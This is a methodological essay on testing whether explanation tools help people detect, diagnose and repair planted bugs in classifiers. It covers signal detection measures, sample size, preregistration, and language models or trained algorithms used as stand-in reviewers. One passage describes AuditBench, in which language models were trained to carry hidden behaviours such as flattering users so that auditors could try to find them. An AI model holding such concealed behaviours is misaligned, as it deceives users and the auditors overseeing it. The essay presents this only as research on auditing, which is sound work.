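Researchers should tell reviewers that some of the models are faulty, but not what the faults are or how to recognise them. FIND's hint about gender terms gave reviewers on the bias tasks an advantage that the other reviewers apparently lacked.

Even reviewers who get no warning about the bugs can learn what to look for as the session goes on. Someone who notices "my husband" in the second model will look for gender words in the third. Researchers can limit this by randomising the order of the models, giving no feedback, showing each planted cue to each reviewer only once, and analysing reviewers' first judgements separately.

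For each model, the reviewer answers three questions in a fixed order. The first, "Is anything wrong with this model?", measures detection. The second, "What is wrong?", measures diagnosis. Reviewers answer it in free text, and raters score the answers without knowing which reviewers saw word clouds. The third, "Which features would you disable?", measures repair. Reviewers must finalize their detection answer before they see the second question, because asking what is wrong suggests that something is.

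A single score would not show which step failed. A reviewer might correctly write "it marks down women's reviews" but then disable the wrong feature, or disable the right one without seeing why it is harmful. To measure repair, the researchers should record which features the reviewer chose to disable as well as the change in the model's errors, since retraining can undo the effect of a good choice.

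Researchers should also keep each person's answers separate from any majority vote. Suppose 80% of reviewers flag a biased model and 55% flag a shifted one, a gap of 25 points. With panels of ten independent reviewers, at least six would flag the biased model 97% of the time and the shifted one 50% of the time. The vote widens the gap to 47 points, even though individual reviewers detect bugs at the same rates as before.

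A study should account for the time a debugging tool takes, because reviewers could spend that time in other ways. If word clouds take ten minutes to read, a fair baseline gives people ten more minutes with the classifier's outputs. The survey by Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni describes two ways to compare the groups. A study can give both groups equal time and compare the improvement, or measure how long each group needs for an equal improvement. Some of the 15 studies measured part of the time involved, but none measured the total time for producing the explanations, collecting feedback and updating the model.

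For local explanations, the choice of examples also affects the time needed. Idahl and colleagues criticise experiments that show people only affected inputs, since selecting those inputs requires already knowing the bug. If the decoy has a coverage of 3.3%, a reviewer who opened reviews at random would need about 69 for a 90% chance of seeing it at least once. A word cloud could save much of that effort, but an experiment with hand-picked examples would not measure the saving.

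### Who should take part

Participants should resemble the people who would use the tool, and they must be able to do the model's task themselves. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni consider fake reviews unsuitable for this kind of study because ordinary people are bad at recognising them. Sentiment is easier to recognise, so crowd workers are a reasonable choice for a study of the shop's sentiment classifier, but not for a study of a classifier that reads X-rays.

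Small groups of convenient volunteers are common. Enouen and Galhotra held six sessions with unpaid computer science graduate students. If four out of six people detect a bug, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 22% to 96%. Practitioners are harder to recruit, and Chen and Talwalkar report that the fraud analysts had to take time from their regular work. One compromise is a large study with crowd workers, followed by a smaller one with engineers to check whether the pattern is similar. (Some researchers also use simulated users as a pilot.)

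### Sensitivity and the tendency to say "faulty"

Suppose reviewers using word clouds flag 80% of biased models, 55% of shifted models and 30% of clean ones. The hit rates of 80% and 55% alone don't measure how well reviewers distinguish faulty models from clean ones, because a suspicious reviewer flags more of both.

Signal detection theory separates these two things. It assumes that every model gives the reviewer some amount of evidence of a fault, and that the reviewer flags the model when the evidence exceeds a threshold. The evidence varies from model to model along one bell curve for clean models and another for faulty ones. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) defines sensitivity, d′, as the distance between the averages of the two curves in standard deviations. With H for the hit rate and F for the false-alarm rate,

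d′ = z(H) − z(F),

where z(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area to its left. For the biased models, d′ = z(0.80) − z(0.30) = 0.84 + 0.52 ≈ 1.37. For the shifted models, d′ = 0.13 + 0.52 = 0.65. A reviewer who guesses has a d′ of 0.

The position of the threshold is the criterion,

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)].

A lower c means that the reviewer needs less evidence to say "faulty". In the example, c is −0.16 for bias and 0.20 for shift, although reviewers couldn't have been stricter about shift because they didn't know which kind of bug they were looking for. The values differ because the formula measures c from the midpoint between the two curves, which moves when d′ changes. Comparing false alarms with and without the tool is a simpler way to see whether it makes people more suspicious.

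An interface can change the criterion without making people more accurate. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) had 290 people judge whether a set of 16 words contained a certain theme. Some got recommendations, with or without explanations, from an AI system that was right 70% of the time. Others explored the evidence without a recommendation or had no help. Sensitivity and overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. But compared with having no help, the criterion was 0.19 lower with recommendations alone and 0.34 lower with recommendations and explanations. Knowledge of the task improved sensitivity but did not affect the criterion, so hiring experts would not necessarily prevent such a shift.

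The groups also differed in speed. People with plain recommendations took 28.9 seconds per decision on average, and those who explored the evidence themselves took 48.5 seconds. Reporting only accuracy would have hidden both effects.

### The claim is an interaction

The rates with word clouds show how many bugs people find with the tool, but not how much it helps. That takes the baseline group. Suppose reviewers without the clouds flag 50% of the biased models and 45% of the shifted ones:

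| | Without the tool | With the tool | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased models | 50% | 80% | 30 points |
| Shifted models | 45% | 55% | 10 points |

The tool adds 20 points more for bias than for shift. The survey's claim requires this kind of difference between two differences, which is called an interaction. Neither the 80% nor the gap between 80% and 55% can establish an interaction, because people may find biased models easier to recognise with or without the tool.

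Whether the tool helps reviewers detect shift depends on how often baseline reviewers flag clean models. If they flag 30% of them, as reviewers with the tool do, the tool raises d′ for shift from 0.40 to 0.65. If they flag only 20%, d′ falls from 0.72 to 0.65 with the tool, and the extra 10 points come from reviewers flagging more models of every kind rather than from better detection.

The interaction can also depend on whether detection is measured in percentage points or d′. If baseline reviewers already caught 90% of the conspicuous bugs, the tool could add no more than 10 points. Researchers should choose bugs that leave room for improvement in both conditions and check whether the two measures lead to the same conclusion. In the example they do, since the gain in d′ is 0.59 larger for bias than for shift.

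### How many judgements

A cell is one type of bug in one condition, so the table has four cells. To have an 80% chance of detecting an interaction of size δ at the 5% significance level, each cell needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × Σ p(1 − p) / δ²

independent judgements. The sum runs over the four cells, and p is the detection rate in each. Here the sum is 0.25 + 0.16 + 0.2475 + 0.2475 = 0.905 and δ = 0.20, so n is about 178, or 712 judgements of faulty models in total. An interaction half as large would need roughly four times as many.

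By contrast, 36 judgements per cell are enough to detect the 30-point gain for bias. A study of that size will probably find a significant gain for bias but not for shift, and it is a common mistake to conclude from this alone that the tool works better on bias. With so few judgements, a real 10-point gain for shift would usually fail to reach significance. To compare the two gains, researchers have to test the difference between them directly.

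Clean models need their own calculation. Detecting a rise in false alarms from 20% to 30% takes about 291 independent judgements in each condition.

### Why more reviewers cannot replace more models

The formula assumes independent judgements, but reviewers of the same model see the same word clouds. Most of them will notice the model's cue if it appears in large type and miss it if it is small. After many judgements of one model, another adds little evidence about how well the tool would work on a different model.

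A simple correction uses the correlation ρ between judgements of the same model. With k models and m judgements of each, the data are worth about

km / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent judgements. Suppose ρ is 0.1 and 178 people each judge one of three models. Their answers are worth only about 26 independent judgements. Even an unlimited number of people would bring that to no more than k/ρ = 30. To reach 178, researchers need more models:

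| Judgements per model | Models per cell | Judgements per cell |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 178 | 178 |
| 5 | 50 | 250 |
| 10 | 34 | 340 |
| 20 | 26 | 520 |

The same models should appear in both conditions, with different reviewers in each. A model that is easy for everyone then raises both rates and has little effect on the difference between them. The table may therefore overstate the number needed, unless the tool's benefit varies a lot between models.

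The plan with ten judgements per model is feasible for small text classifiers. It needs 34 biased models, 34 shifted ones and a clean twin for each, for a total of 136. If every reviewer judges eight models, one for each of the four kinds of planted bug and four clean ones, the study needs 170 people per condition. Reviewers differ in how suspicious they are, so one person's answers are not fully independent, and neither are different people's answers about the same model. A mixed-effects model can handle both problems because it estimates the variation between people and between classifiers along with the tool's effect. Benk and Miller used mixed-effects models because each of their participants made 20 judgements.

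The 34 models must differ in more than their random starting weights, so researchers should use different cues and, if possible, different ways of planting them. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) gave language models 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, and used several training procedures for each. Averaged over its tools, an AI investigator found the behaviour in 51.3% of attempts on models trained with the easiest procedure and 22.2% with the hardest. A study that used only one procedure might measure that procedure's difficulty more than the tool's quality.

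### Fixing the plan in advance

Recording detection, diagnosis, repair and time gives researchers four chances to find an effect by chance. If the tool had no effect and the four measures were independent, at least one would still reach the 5% significance level about 19% of the time. Preregistration, which means publishing the plan before collecting data, prevents researchers from choosing the main outcome after seeing the results. For this study, the main outcome would be the interaction in detection, and the plan would also fix the visibility grades, sample size and scoring rules.

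Researchers should state in the plan whom they will exclude. Benk and Miller recruited 320 people and analysed 290, which is not unusual for an online study. But if the word clouds confuse some reviewers and the researchers exclude those reviewers, the tool will look better than it is. The main analysis should therefore include everyone who started, and only a secondary analysis should exclude anyone.

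### What an ideal reviewer could have done

A low detection rate for shift could mean that the word clouds contain almost no sign of the bug, or that people miss a sign that is there. These two problems have different remedies, and the survey's remark that some bugs are "imperceptible" in global explanations could describe either.

The decision-theoretic account by Guo and colleagues can separate them. It treats an explanation as information for a decision and compares real people with an ideal user who knows all the relevant probabilities. R_V, introduced earlier, is the ideal user's average score given everything on display. The account defines three values:

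- **Theoretic value** is R_V − R_∅, where R_∅ is the best average score of someone who knows only the base rates.
- **Human-complementary value** is R_V − R_A, where R_A is the best average score of someone who sees only the decisions people made without the explanation.
- **Behavioural value** is the actual change in people's average score when they get the explanation.

Suppose the shop must decide whether to release each model. A correct decision scores 1 and a wrong one 0, and half of the models are faulty, so R_∅ = 0.5. Given the rates above and 20% false alarms in the baseline group, reviewers judge biased and clean models correctly 65% of the time without the tool and 75% with it, so the tool's behavioural value is 0.10. They judge shifted and clean models correctly 62.5% of the time in both conditions, so the behavioural value there is zero.

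Suppose that an ideal user of the clouds would reach 65% on shift. The human-complementary value would then be only 0.025, so training reviewers would achieve almost nothing, and the shop should change the display, perhaps by adding electronics reviews. If the ideal user would reach 95%, the value would be 0.325. In that case the clouds contain the information, and better instructions or highlighting might help people use it.

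The human-complementary value is also a reason to run the baseline group first. Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which people judged whether product reviews were positive. In most conditions, the explanations added almost no information beyond what people's own decisions already contained. The measured effects on accuracy were between −2 and +1 percentage points. Researchers could have predicted these small effects from a pilot without explanations.

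In a debugging study, the hard part is estimating R_V, the ideal user's score. If every model's word clouds are unique, an ideal user fitted to the data can memorise which models are faulty and will appear perfect. Guo and colleagues avoid this in their own examples by grouping similar cases and checking the score on held-out data. With 136 models, the estimate would still be rough. The ideal user also knows how often the researchers planted each cue, whereas a real reviewer would not.

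In the same framework, Guo and colleagues score an audit 1 if the researcher names the right bias in the training data and 0 otherwise, which measures diagnosis. They score debugging by the corrected model's accuracy on new data, which measures repair.

The scores can also reflect realistic base rates and how bad each type of error is. If only one in 20 of the shop's models is biased, a reviewer with the tool correctly flags 4% of all models and wrongly flags 28.5%, so about seven out of eight flagged models are sound. The tool catches more biased models than the baseline but also holds back more sound ones, so it is worth using only if missing a biased model is at least six times as bad as holding back a sound one. For shift at the same base rate, the factor is 19.

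### Preferences are a different outcome

Some studies of global explanations measure only which explanation people prefer. *GNNXEMPLAR* (Armgaan, Jain and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool for graph neural networks, which classify the nodes of a network, such as the users of a website. The tool explains each class with rules in plain language. In the study, 60 people each made five comparisons between an explanation written as text and the same explanation drawn as a diagram. They preferred the text in 200 of the 300 comparisons (p < 0.0001).

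That test treats 300 answers from 60 people as independent. The researchers also counted by person and found that 45 of the 60 chose text more often, which is good evidence of a preference. But the answers concern only five explanations, and none of the questions had a right answer. A person could prefer the text because it is shorter and still miss a bug in it.

The tool did reveal a bug, but Armgaan and colleagues found it themselves, not the study's participants. In one dataset, inactive users mostly connect to active ones, but the tool's rule for inactive users described connections to other inactive users. The researchers checked the model's outputs and concluded that it had learned the wrong pattern. They could have tested detection by showing participants this rule beside one from a model that had learned the right pattern and asking which model, if either, was faulty.

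People can prefer a tool that makes their decisions worse. Chen and Talwalkar describe an experiment on matching documents, a stand-in for assigning reviewers to scientific papers. Most participants who saw highlights from popular explanation methods believed the highlights helped, but they made significantly worse decisions than people without them. Highlights designed for the task, which marked similar passages in the two documents, improved decisions.

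Automatic scores cannot replace a detection test either. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports that measures of how faithfully a heat map reflects a model did not predict whether the heat map would help people in practice.

### Is there a shared benchmark?

Results from different laboratories are hard to combine, even when each study is sound. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni point out that the interface, the wording, the participants and their pay all influence a user study. They also repeat other researchers' complaint that the bugs are often too easy or unrealistic, and they call for a standard setup or benchmark. In the same year, Idahl and colleagues proposed a collection of decoy datasets and verified buggy models.

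Several collections now exist, but none fully meets that need. Researchers have built many benchmarks for spurious correlations, but these test methods of training better models, not human reviewers. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, found that results differ substantially between these benchmarks and that the best methods on one can do poorly on another. Later teams were able to reuse the 12 trojans that Casper and colleagues planted to test new tools on people. However, all 12 were in one network, and the survey included no network without trojans.

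AuditBench is the closest to a general collection. It contains 56 language models that anyone can use, with behaviours that range from subtle to overt. But every model has a planted behaviour, so researchers would have to add clean models to count false alarms. The investigator also gets ten guesses and needs only one to be correct, so wrong guesses are not penalised. Sheshadri and colleagues tested it with an AI investigator, not with people.

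They chose an AI investigator partly because people who have learned the answers cannot take the same test again. In the shop's study, publishing the 68 faulty models would make them unusable for testing any later reviewer who had read about them. To create a lasting benchmark for people, researchers would have to publish the method for planting and grading bugs, and keep producing new bugs.

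## Simulated users and language models in place of human reviewers

The study designed above would need 340 reviewers to test a single tool. To avoid recruiting so many people, researchers have tried replacing them with algorithms trained on examples to answer the reviewer's question, and with language models that play the part of a participant, a judge or an engineer.

### Training an algorithm to find the bug

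Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, call their method SimEvals. The researchers first fix the question a reviewer would have to answer, for example whether a model's training data contained a certain fault. They also choose a dataset and a type of model. The method then has three steps:

1. **Generate cases.** For each case, the researchers take a random part of the dataset, add the fault with probability ½, and train a model on the result. They draw S people from the data and record each person's details, the model's prediction and the explanation of that prediction. The right answer is whether they added the fault.
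2. **Train the algorithm.** It learns to predict the right answer from this material, using up to 1,000 cases.
3. **Test it on 250 new cases.** Its accuracy is a measure of how much the material reveals about the fault. Guessing would give about 50%.

The algorithm has to handle a set of explanations in no particular order, so it converts each person's record o into a list of numbers g(o) and adds up the lists. Its answer is h(g(o₁) + … + g(o_S)), where g and h are small neural networks.

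Chen and colleagues tested it on a fault from the census study, in which 4 of 11 data scientists noticed that the age of some high earners had become 38. The algorithm saw SHAP scores, LIME scores, the feature scores of an additive model, or predictions alone:

| Material | 1 person | 10 people | 100 people | 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 63.2% | 84.0% | 99.8% | 100% |
| Additive model | 64.8% | 87.7% | 100% | 100% |
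| LIME | 55.2% | 56.9% | 64.5% | 75.9% |
| Predictions alone | 57.5% | 57.4% | 58.2% | 67.3% |

These scores depend on how strong the fault is. The census study describes changing the age of 10% of high earners, but Chen and colleagues found that changing 30% reproduced its published plots much better. If the study did change 30%, its data scientists missed a fault about three times as strong as described. The table apparently uses the 30% version too. With 1,000 people and 5% of high earners changed, accuracy was 81% for SHAP and 59% for the additive model. At 10%, accuracy was 82% and 75% but varied widely between runs.

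### Why one explanation was not enough

A rough calculation accounts for most of the effect of sample size. In the earlier example of 10,000 people with 2,400 high earners, changing 30% of the high earners would move 720 people to age 38, where there were already about 250. About 9.7% of the people in the data would then be 38. Suppose an algorithm recognises the fault whenever its set includes a 38-year-old, and otherwise answers that there is no fault. Its accuracy would be

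1 − ½ × (1 − 0.097)^S,

which is 55% for one person, 82% for ten and almost 100% for a hundred. The measured figures for SHAP are 63%, 84% and 99.8%.

A single local explanation usually describes someone the fault doesn't affect. Even an explanation for a 38-year-old is hard to judge alone, because a high score for age looks odd only when compared with the scores of people aged 37 and 39. If a researcher plots the SHAP scores for age of 1,000 people against their ages, the local explanations together form a global one, and the plot shows the spike at age 38.

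Collecting many explanations does not always help, though. LIME reached only 76% with 1,000 people, perhaps because it approximates the model over a neighbourhood around each person and so smooths out a spike one year wide. A bar chart of mean importance would also hide the spike, even with perfect SHAP scores, because it would give one number for all ages. Detecting a rare trigger, such as a hospital tag on one X-ray in a thousand, takes a much larger sample.

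### The same test with crowd workers

Chen and colleagues then gave the task to 80 crowd workers, 20 for each kind of material. For each model, the workers saw scatter plots covering 1,000 people, one plot per attribute, and said whether the model had a bug. They practised on 15 models, with feedback after every five, and then judged 15 more without feedback.

| Material | Algorithm | Crowd workers (95% interval) |
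|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 100% | 67.4% (± 11.5) |
| Additive model | 100% | 64.4% (± 7.2) |
| LIME | 75.9% | 48.0% (± 5.4) |
| Predictions alone | 67.3% | 40.7% (± 5.2) |

Workers given SHAP or the additive model did significantly better than those given LIME (p = 0.041 and 0.036) or predictions alone (p = 0.001 for both). SHAP and the additive model did not differ significantly, and neither did LIME and predictions alone. The algorithm therefore correctly identified the two useful displays.

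The algorithm was a poor guide to how well people would do. Where the algorithm was perfect, the average worker got about 10 of the 15 models right. Individual scores with SHAP had a standard deviation of 27 percentage points, so probably only some workers learned what to look for. With LIME, the algorithm found some information, but people did no better than guessing.

The workers who saw only predictions did worse than guessing, perhaps because they picked up a false rule during practice. The gap of 24 to 27 points between them and the two successful groups, SHAP and the additive model, therefore seems to overstate how much those tools helped. Those two groups beat guessing by 14 to 17 points.

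This is one of the better detection tests because it included sound models and a baseline. However, overall accuracy doesn't separate sensitivity from the tendency to say "faulty". The practice also taught workers to recognise this particular fault, which gave them a large advantage over the data scientists, who had no feedback. The result is therefore little evidence of how well people detect bugs when they don't know what kind to expect.

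### What the algorithm's accuracy can prove

The algorithm's accuracy gives a lower limit for R_V, the ideal reviewer's average score, which is the best anyone could achieve with the same material. If the algorithm scores 95% on new cases, R_V must be at least 95%, apart from chance variation in the test. A high score therefore shows that the display contains a sign of the bug, but people may be unable to see it, as the LIME results show.

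A low score is harder to interpret. In an earlier workshop paper, *Simulated User Studies for Explanation Evaluation*, Chen, Plumb and colleagues argue that an explanation can help a person only if it contains information that predicts the right answer. This is true, but an algorithm can miss this information even when the explanation contains it. When Chen and colleagues changed their algorithm to place the records side by side instead of adding them up, its accuracy with SHAP scores for 100 people fell from 99.8% to 57.9%. It needed 4.5 times as many training cases to recover. A method based on decision trees also did badly on this kind of task. Anyone who had tried only these versions might have rejected SHAP, even though it turned out to help people.

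People also already know things that the algorithm has to learn from its training cases. A person knows that nothing special happens to incomes at 38, and a physician knows that asthma does not protect against pneumonia. This knowledge could let someone recognise a fault in the first model they see. It helps less when the fault involves an arbitrary signal, such as a pattern of pixels, because people have no prior knowledge of it.

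A test with dog photographs supports treating low scores as a warning. Chen and colleagues recreated the mislabelled models from the 2020 study of quality testers. Their algorithm detected the fault with over 95% accuracy from the photographs and predicted labels, but only 50–65% from heat maps. This agrees with the behaviour of the human testers, who had relied on wrong labels and rarely mentioned the heat maps. Another algorithm might detect the fault more accurately from the maps.

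A more basic limit of the method is that researchers must already know what fault to add, since the algorithm learns from labelled examples of it. They also need hundreds of models with and without it, which is feasible for small classifiers but would be very expensive for large language models.

### Language models as participants

A language model needs no labelled examples of the bug and has some of the general knowledge that a trained algorithm lacks. In an early test, *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs* (2024) reproduced most of the conclusions of one human study of explanations, though the results varied with the language model. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley, 2026) made a much larger comparison, using 14 language models and adapted versions of five published human studies. It measured how similarly people and language models ranked the conditions, and the average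 was 0.65 on a scale from −1 (reverse order) to 1 (same order).

None of the five studies asked people whether a model was faulty. In the closest one, 70 healthcare professionals tried to improve a diabetes classifier by changing its training data. They saw statistics about the data, global explanations of the model (feature importance and decision rules), or both. People improved the classifier most with both and least with the global explanations alone.

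The average correlation for this study, 0.57, is weaker evidence than it sounds, because there are only six ways to order three conditions and half of them give a positive correlation. Six language models reproduced the human order exactly, six swapped two neighbouring conditions, and two had a correlation of −0.5. The task was also noisy. Each language model made five attempts per run, and the best was the one that scored highest on a test set of 116 patients. In a sample of fourth attempts, almost half of the new best scores came from getting one more patient right. In about a fifth of the sampled responses, the language model misread the numbers or rules it had received.

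Kenny and colleagues also explain when a language model can be inaccurate and still produce the right order. Let μ₁ and μ₂ be people's average scores in two conditions, and ε₁ and ε₂ the amounts by which the language model's averages differ from them. The order is certain to stay the same if

|ε₁ − ε₂| < |μ₁ − μ₂|.

If a language model's scores are all off by the same amount, they still show which of two conditions scores higher. Consistent with this, the language models agreed with people more often when the difference between the human averages was large.

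For the claim about FIND, the right order is not enough, because the claim is an interaction. Suppose people's detection rates are the ones from the shop example, and a language model takes the same test:

| | People, without and with the tool | Gain | Language model, without and with the tool | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased models | 50% and 80% | 30 points | 90% and 95% | 5 points |
| Shifted models | 45% and 55% | 10 points | 60% and 75% | 15 points |

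The hypothetical language model correctly ranks the tool above the baseline for both kinds of bug and meets the condition both times. But it gets the interaction between tool and bug type backwards, because it finds most of the biased models without help and has little room to improve. This could easily happen with a sentiment classifier. Kenny and colleagues found that language models did so well on a text classification task without explanations that explanations could add little.

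People's answers also vary more than language models' answers do. In *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation* (2026), 216 people disagreed significantly more than 14 language models when rating explanations of recommendations. A researcher who used the variation in the models' ratings to set the sample size for a human study would probably recruit too few people.

Work outside explanation research also suggests caution. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) found in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* that when small changes in wording greatly altered a question's meaning, language models' answers differed clearly from people's. They recommend checking language models against people for every new application. Gröner and Chiou (2026) compared GPT-4o with 30 people in *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style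 task* and concluded that the model did not simulate them accurately.

Preparing the material can also remove a bug before the language model sees it. *ConSim* (2025) uses language models as stand-in users of concept lists, some with 500 entries. To keep the prompts short, it includes a concept in the global explanation only if its normalised importance exceeds 0.05 for at least one class. A concept that matters in very few texts could fall below that threshold, and the test would then not measure whether a reviewer could have spotted it.

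### Language models as judges

Asking a language model for its opinion of an explanation is easier than setting it a task. *XAI-Arena* (Hu Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues, 2026) had GPT-5.4 rate explanations from five methods on eight qualities, such as clarity and faithfulness to the model. GPT-5.4 rated them from four points of view, including that of a developer looking for faults. Its ratings had a correlation of 0.69 with those of 48 people, who each rated six explanations of a single case.

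GPT-5.4 rated global explanations as more faithful than local ones (averaging 4.9 and 4.1 out of 7). But it received only the explanations and a task description, so it could not check them against the model being explained. For SHAP and LIME, Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues compared its faithfulness ratings with a direct test, which measured how much the output changed when they removed the features that an explanation ranked highest. The correlation was −0.13. The ratings were much more closely related to how stable the explanations were, possibly because SHAP scored higher than LIME on both.

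Ratings of this kind, whether from people or a language model, would probably not have exposed the summaries that misled the law students, because those summaries were clear and looked reasonable.

### Language models as engineers

Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (August 2026), in *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs*, propose measuring how much explanation methods help with repair instead. Their benchmark, EvalXRL, is for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to earn rewards. A language model would receive a faulty program, its source code and one explanation method, and try to fix the program. It could use the method repeatedly to test possible causes of the fault. The paper contains a design and hypotheses but no results.

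Diagnosing the planned faults should require working out how they affect the program's behaviour, not just reading its code. They include:

- A program that collects treasure gives too little weight to future rewards (a discount factor of 0.3 instead of 0.99), so it settles for small treasures nearby.
- The temperature sensor of a cooling system reads 5°C too high.
- A cooling system trained on summer weather has to work in winter.
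- A traffic-light controller trained on quiet periods has to handle rush hour.

The last two are distribution shifts with no mistake in the code. Rachum and colleagues plan to start with three or four methods. The first candidates are a breakdown of the reward into its sources, comparisons with other actions the program could have taken, and explanations in plain language. They may later add methods that summarise the whole program, such as turning it into a decision tree.

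The score for a repair is

(P_after − P_faulty) / (P_sound − P_faulty),

where each P is the program's performance. If the faulty program scores 40, a sound one 100 and the repaired one 85, the repair score is 45/60 = 0.75. The main results limit the score to between 0 and 1, but Rachum and colleagues will also report it without limits, so that a repair that makes things worse remains visible. If the language model scores 0.60 without any explanation method, the method gets credit for only 0.15. In another condition, the language model receives a description of the fault, which helps separate the difficulty of diagnosis from that of repair.

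This baseline matters because the language model can read the code and may find a faulty discount factor of 0.3 without using an explanation. It may also recognize common faults from its training. Rachum and colleagues expect at least one explanation method to make repair worse for some fault, by drawing attention to a real symptom that isn't the cause.

The benchmark would not measure detection, because the language model is told from the start that the program is faulty. It also would not measure diagnosis directly, because a good repair counts even if the language model never identifies the cause. Rachum and colleagues call the benchmark "a filter, not a substitute" until they have compared its results with people's judgments, and they suggest interviewing about 12 people.

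### When a stand-in is enough

Stand-ins are most useful for planning a human study. A trained algorithm can show that one explanation is not enough, that a planted bug is too weak to leave a sign, or that one display contains far more information than another. Chen and colleagues used one this way when they chose to show crowd workers plots of 1,000 people. Before rejecting a display for a low score, researchers should try several algorithms and more training data, and check whether domain experts see something the algorithms missed.

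If a company plans to have a language model look for bugs, it should test that language model with and without the explanations, since results from human reviewers would be only indirect evidence of how well it finds them. The test still needs to include models without bugs, because a language model can raise false alarms too.

Any claim about how often people detect bugs needs to be tested with human reviewers, especially when reviewers aren't warned that there may be a bug, when the task depends on expertise, or when the expected difference between two tools is small. A language model that has matched people on one task may not match them on the next, so it needs to be checked against human reviewers on each new task.

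A trained algorithm can also help interpret a human study. For the shop, it could estimate the ideal reviewer's score on shifted models, which would help the shop decide whether to change the word clouds or train the reviewers. The algorithm would probably need to learn from several hundred small classifiers, more than the 136 in the planned study.
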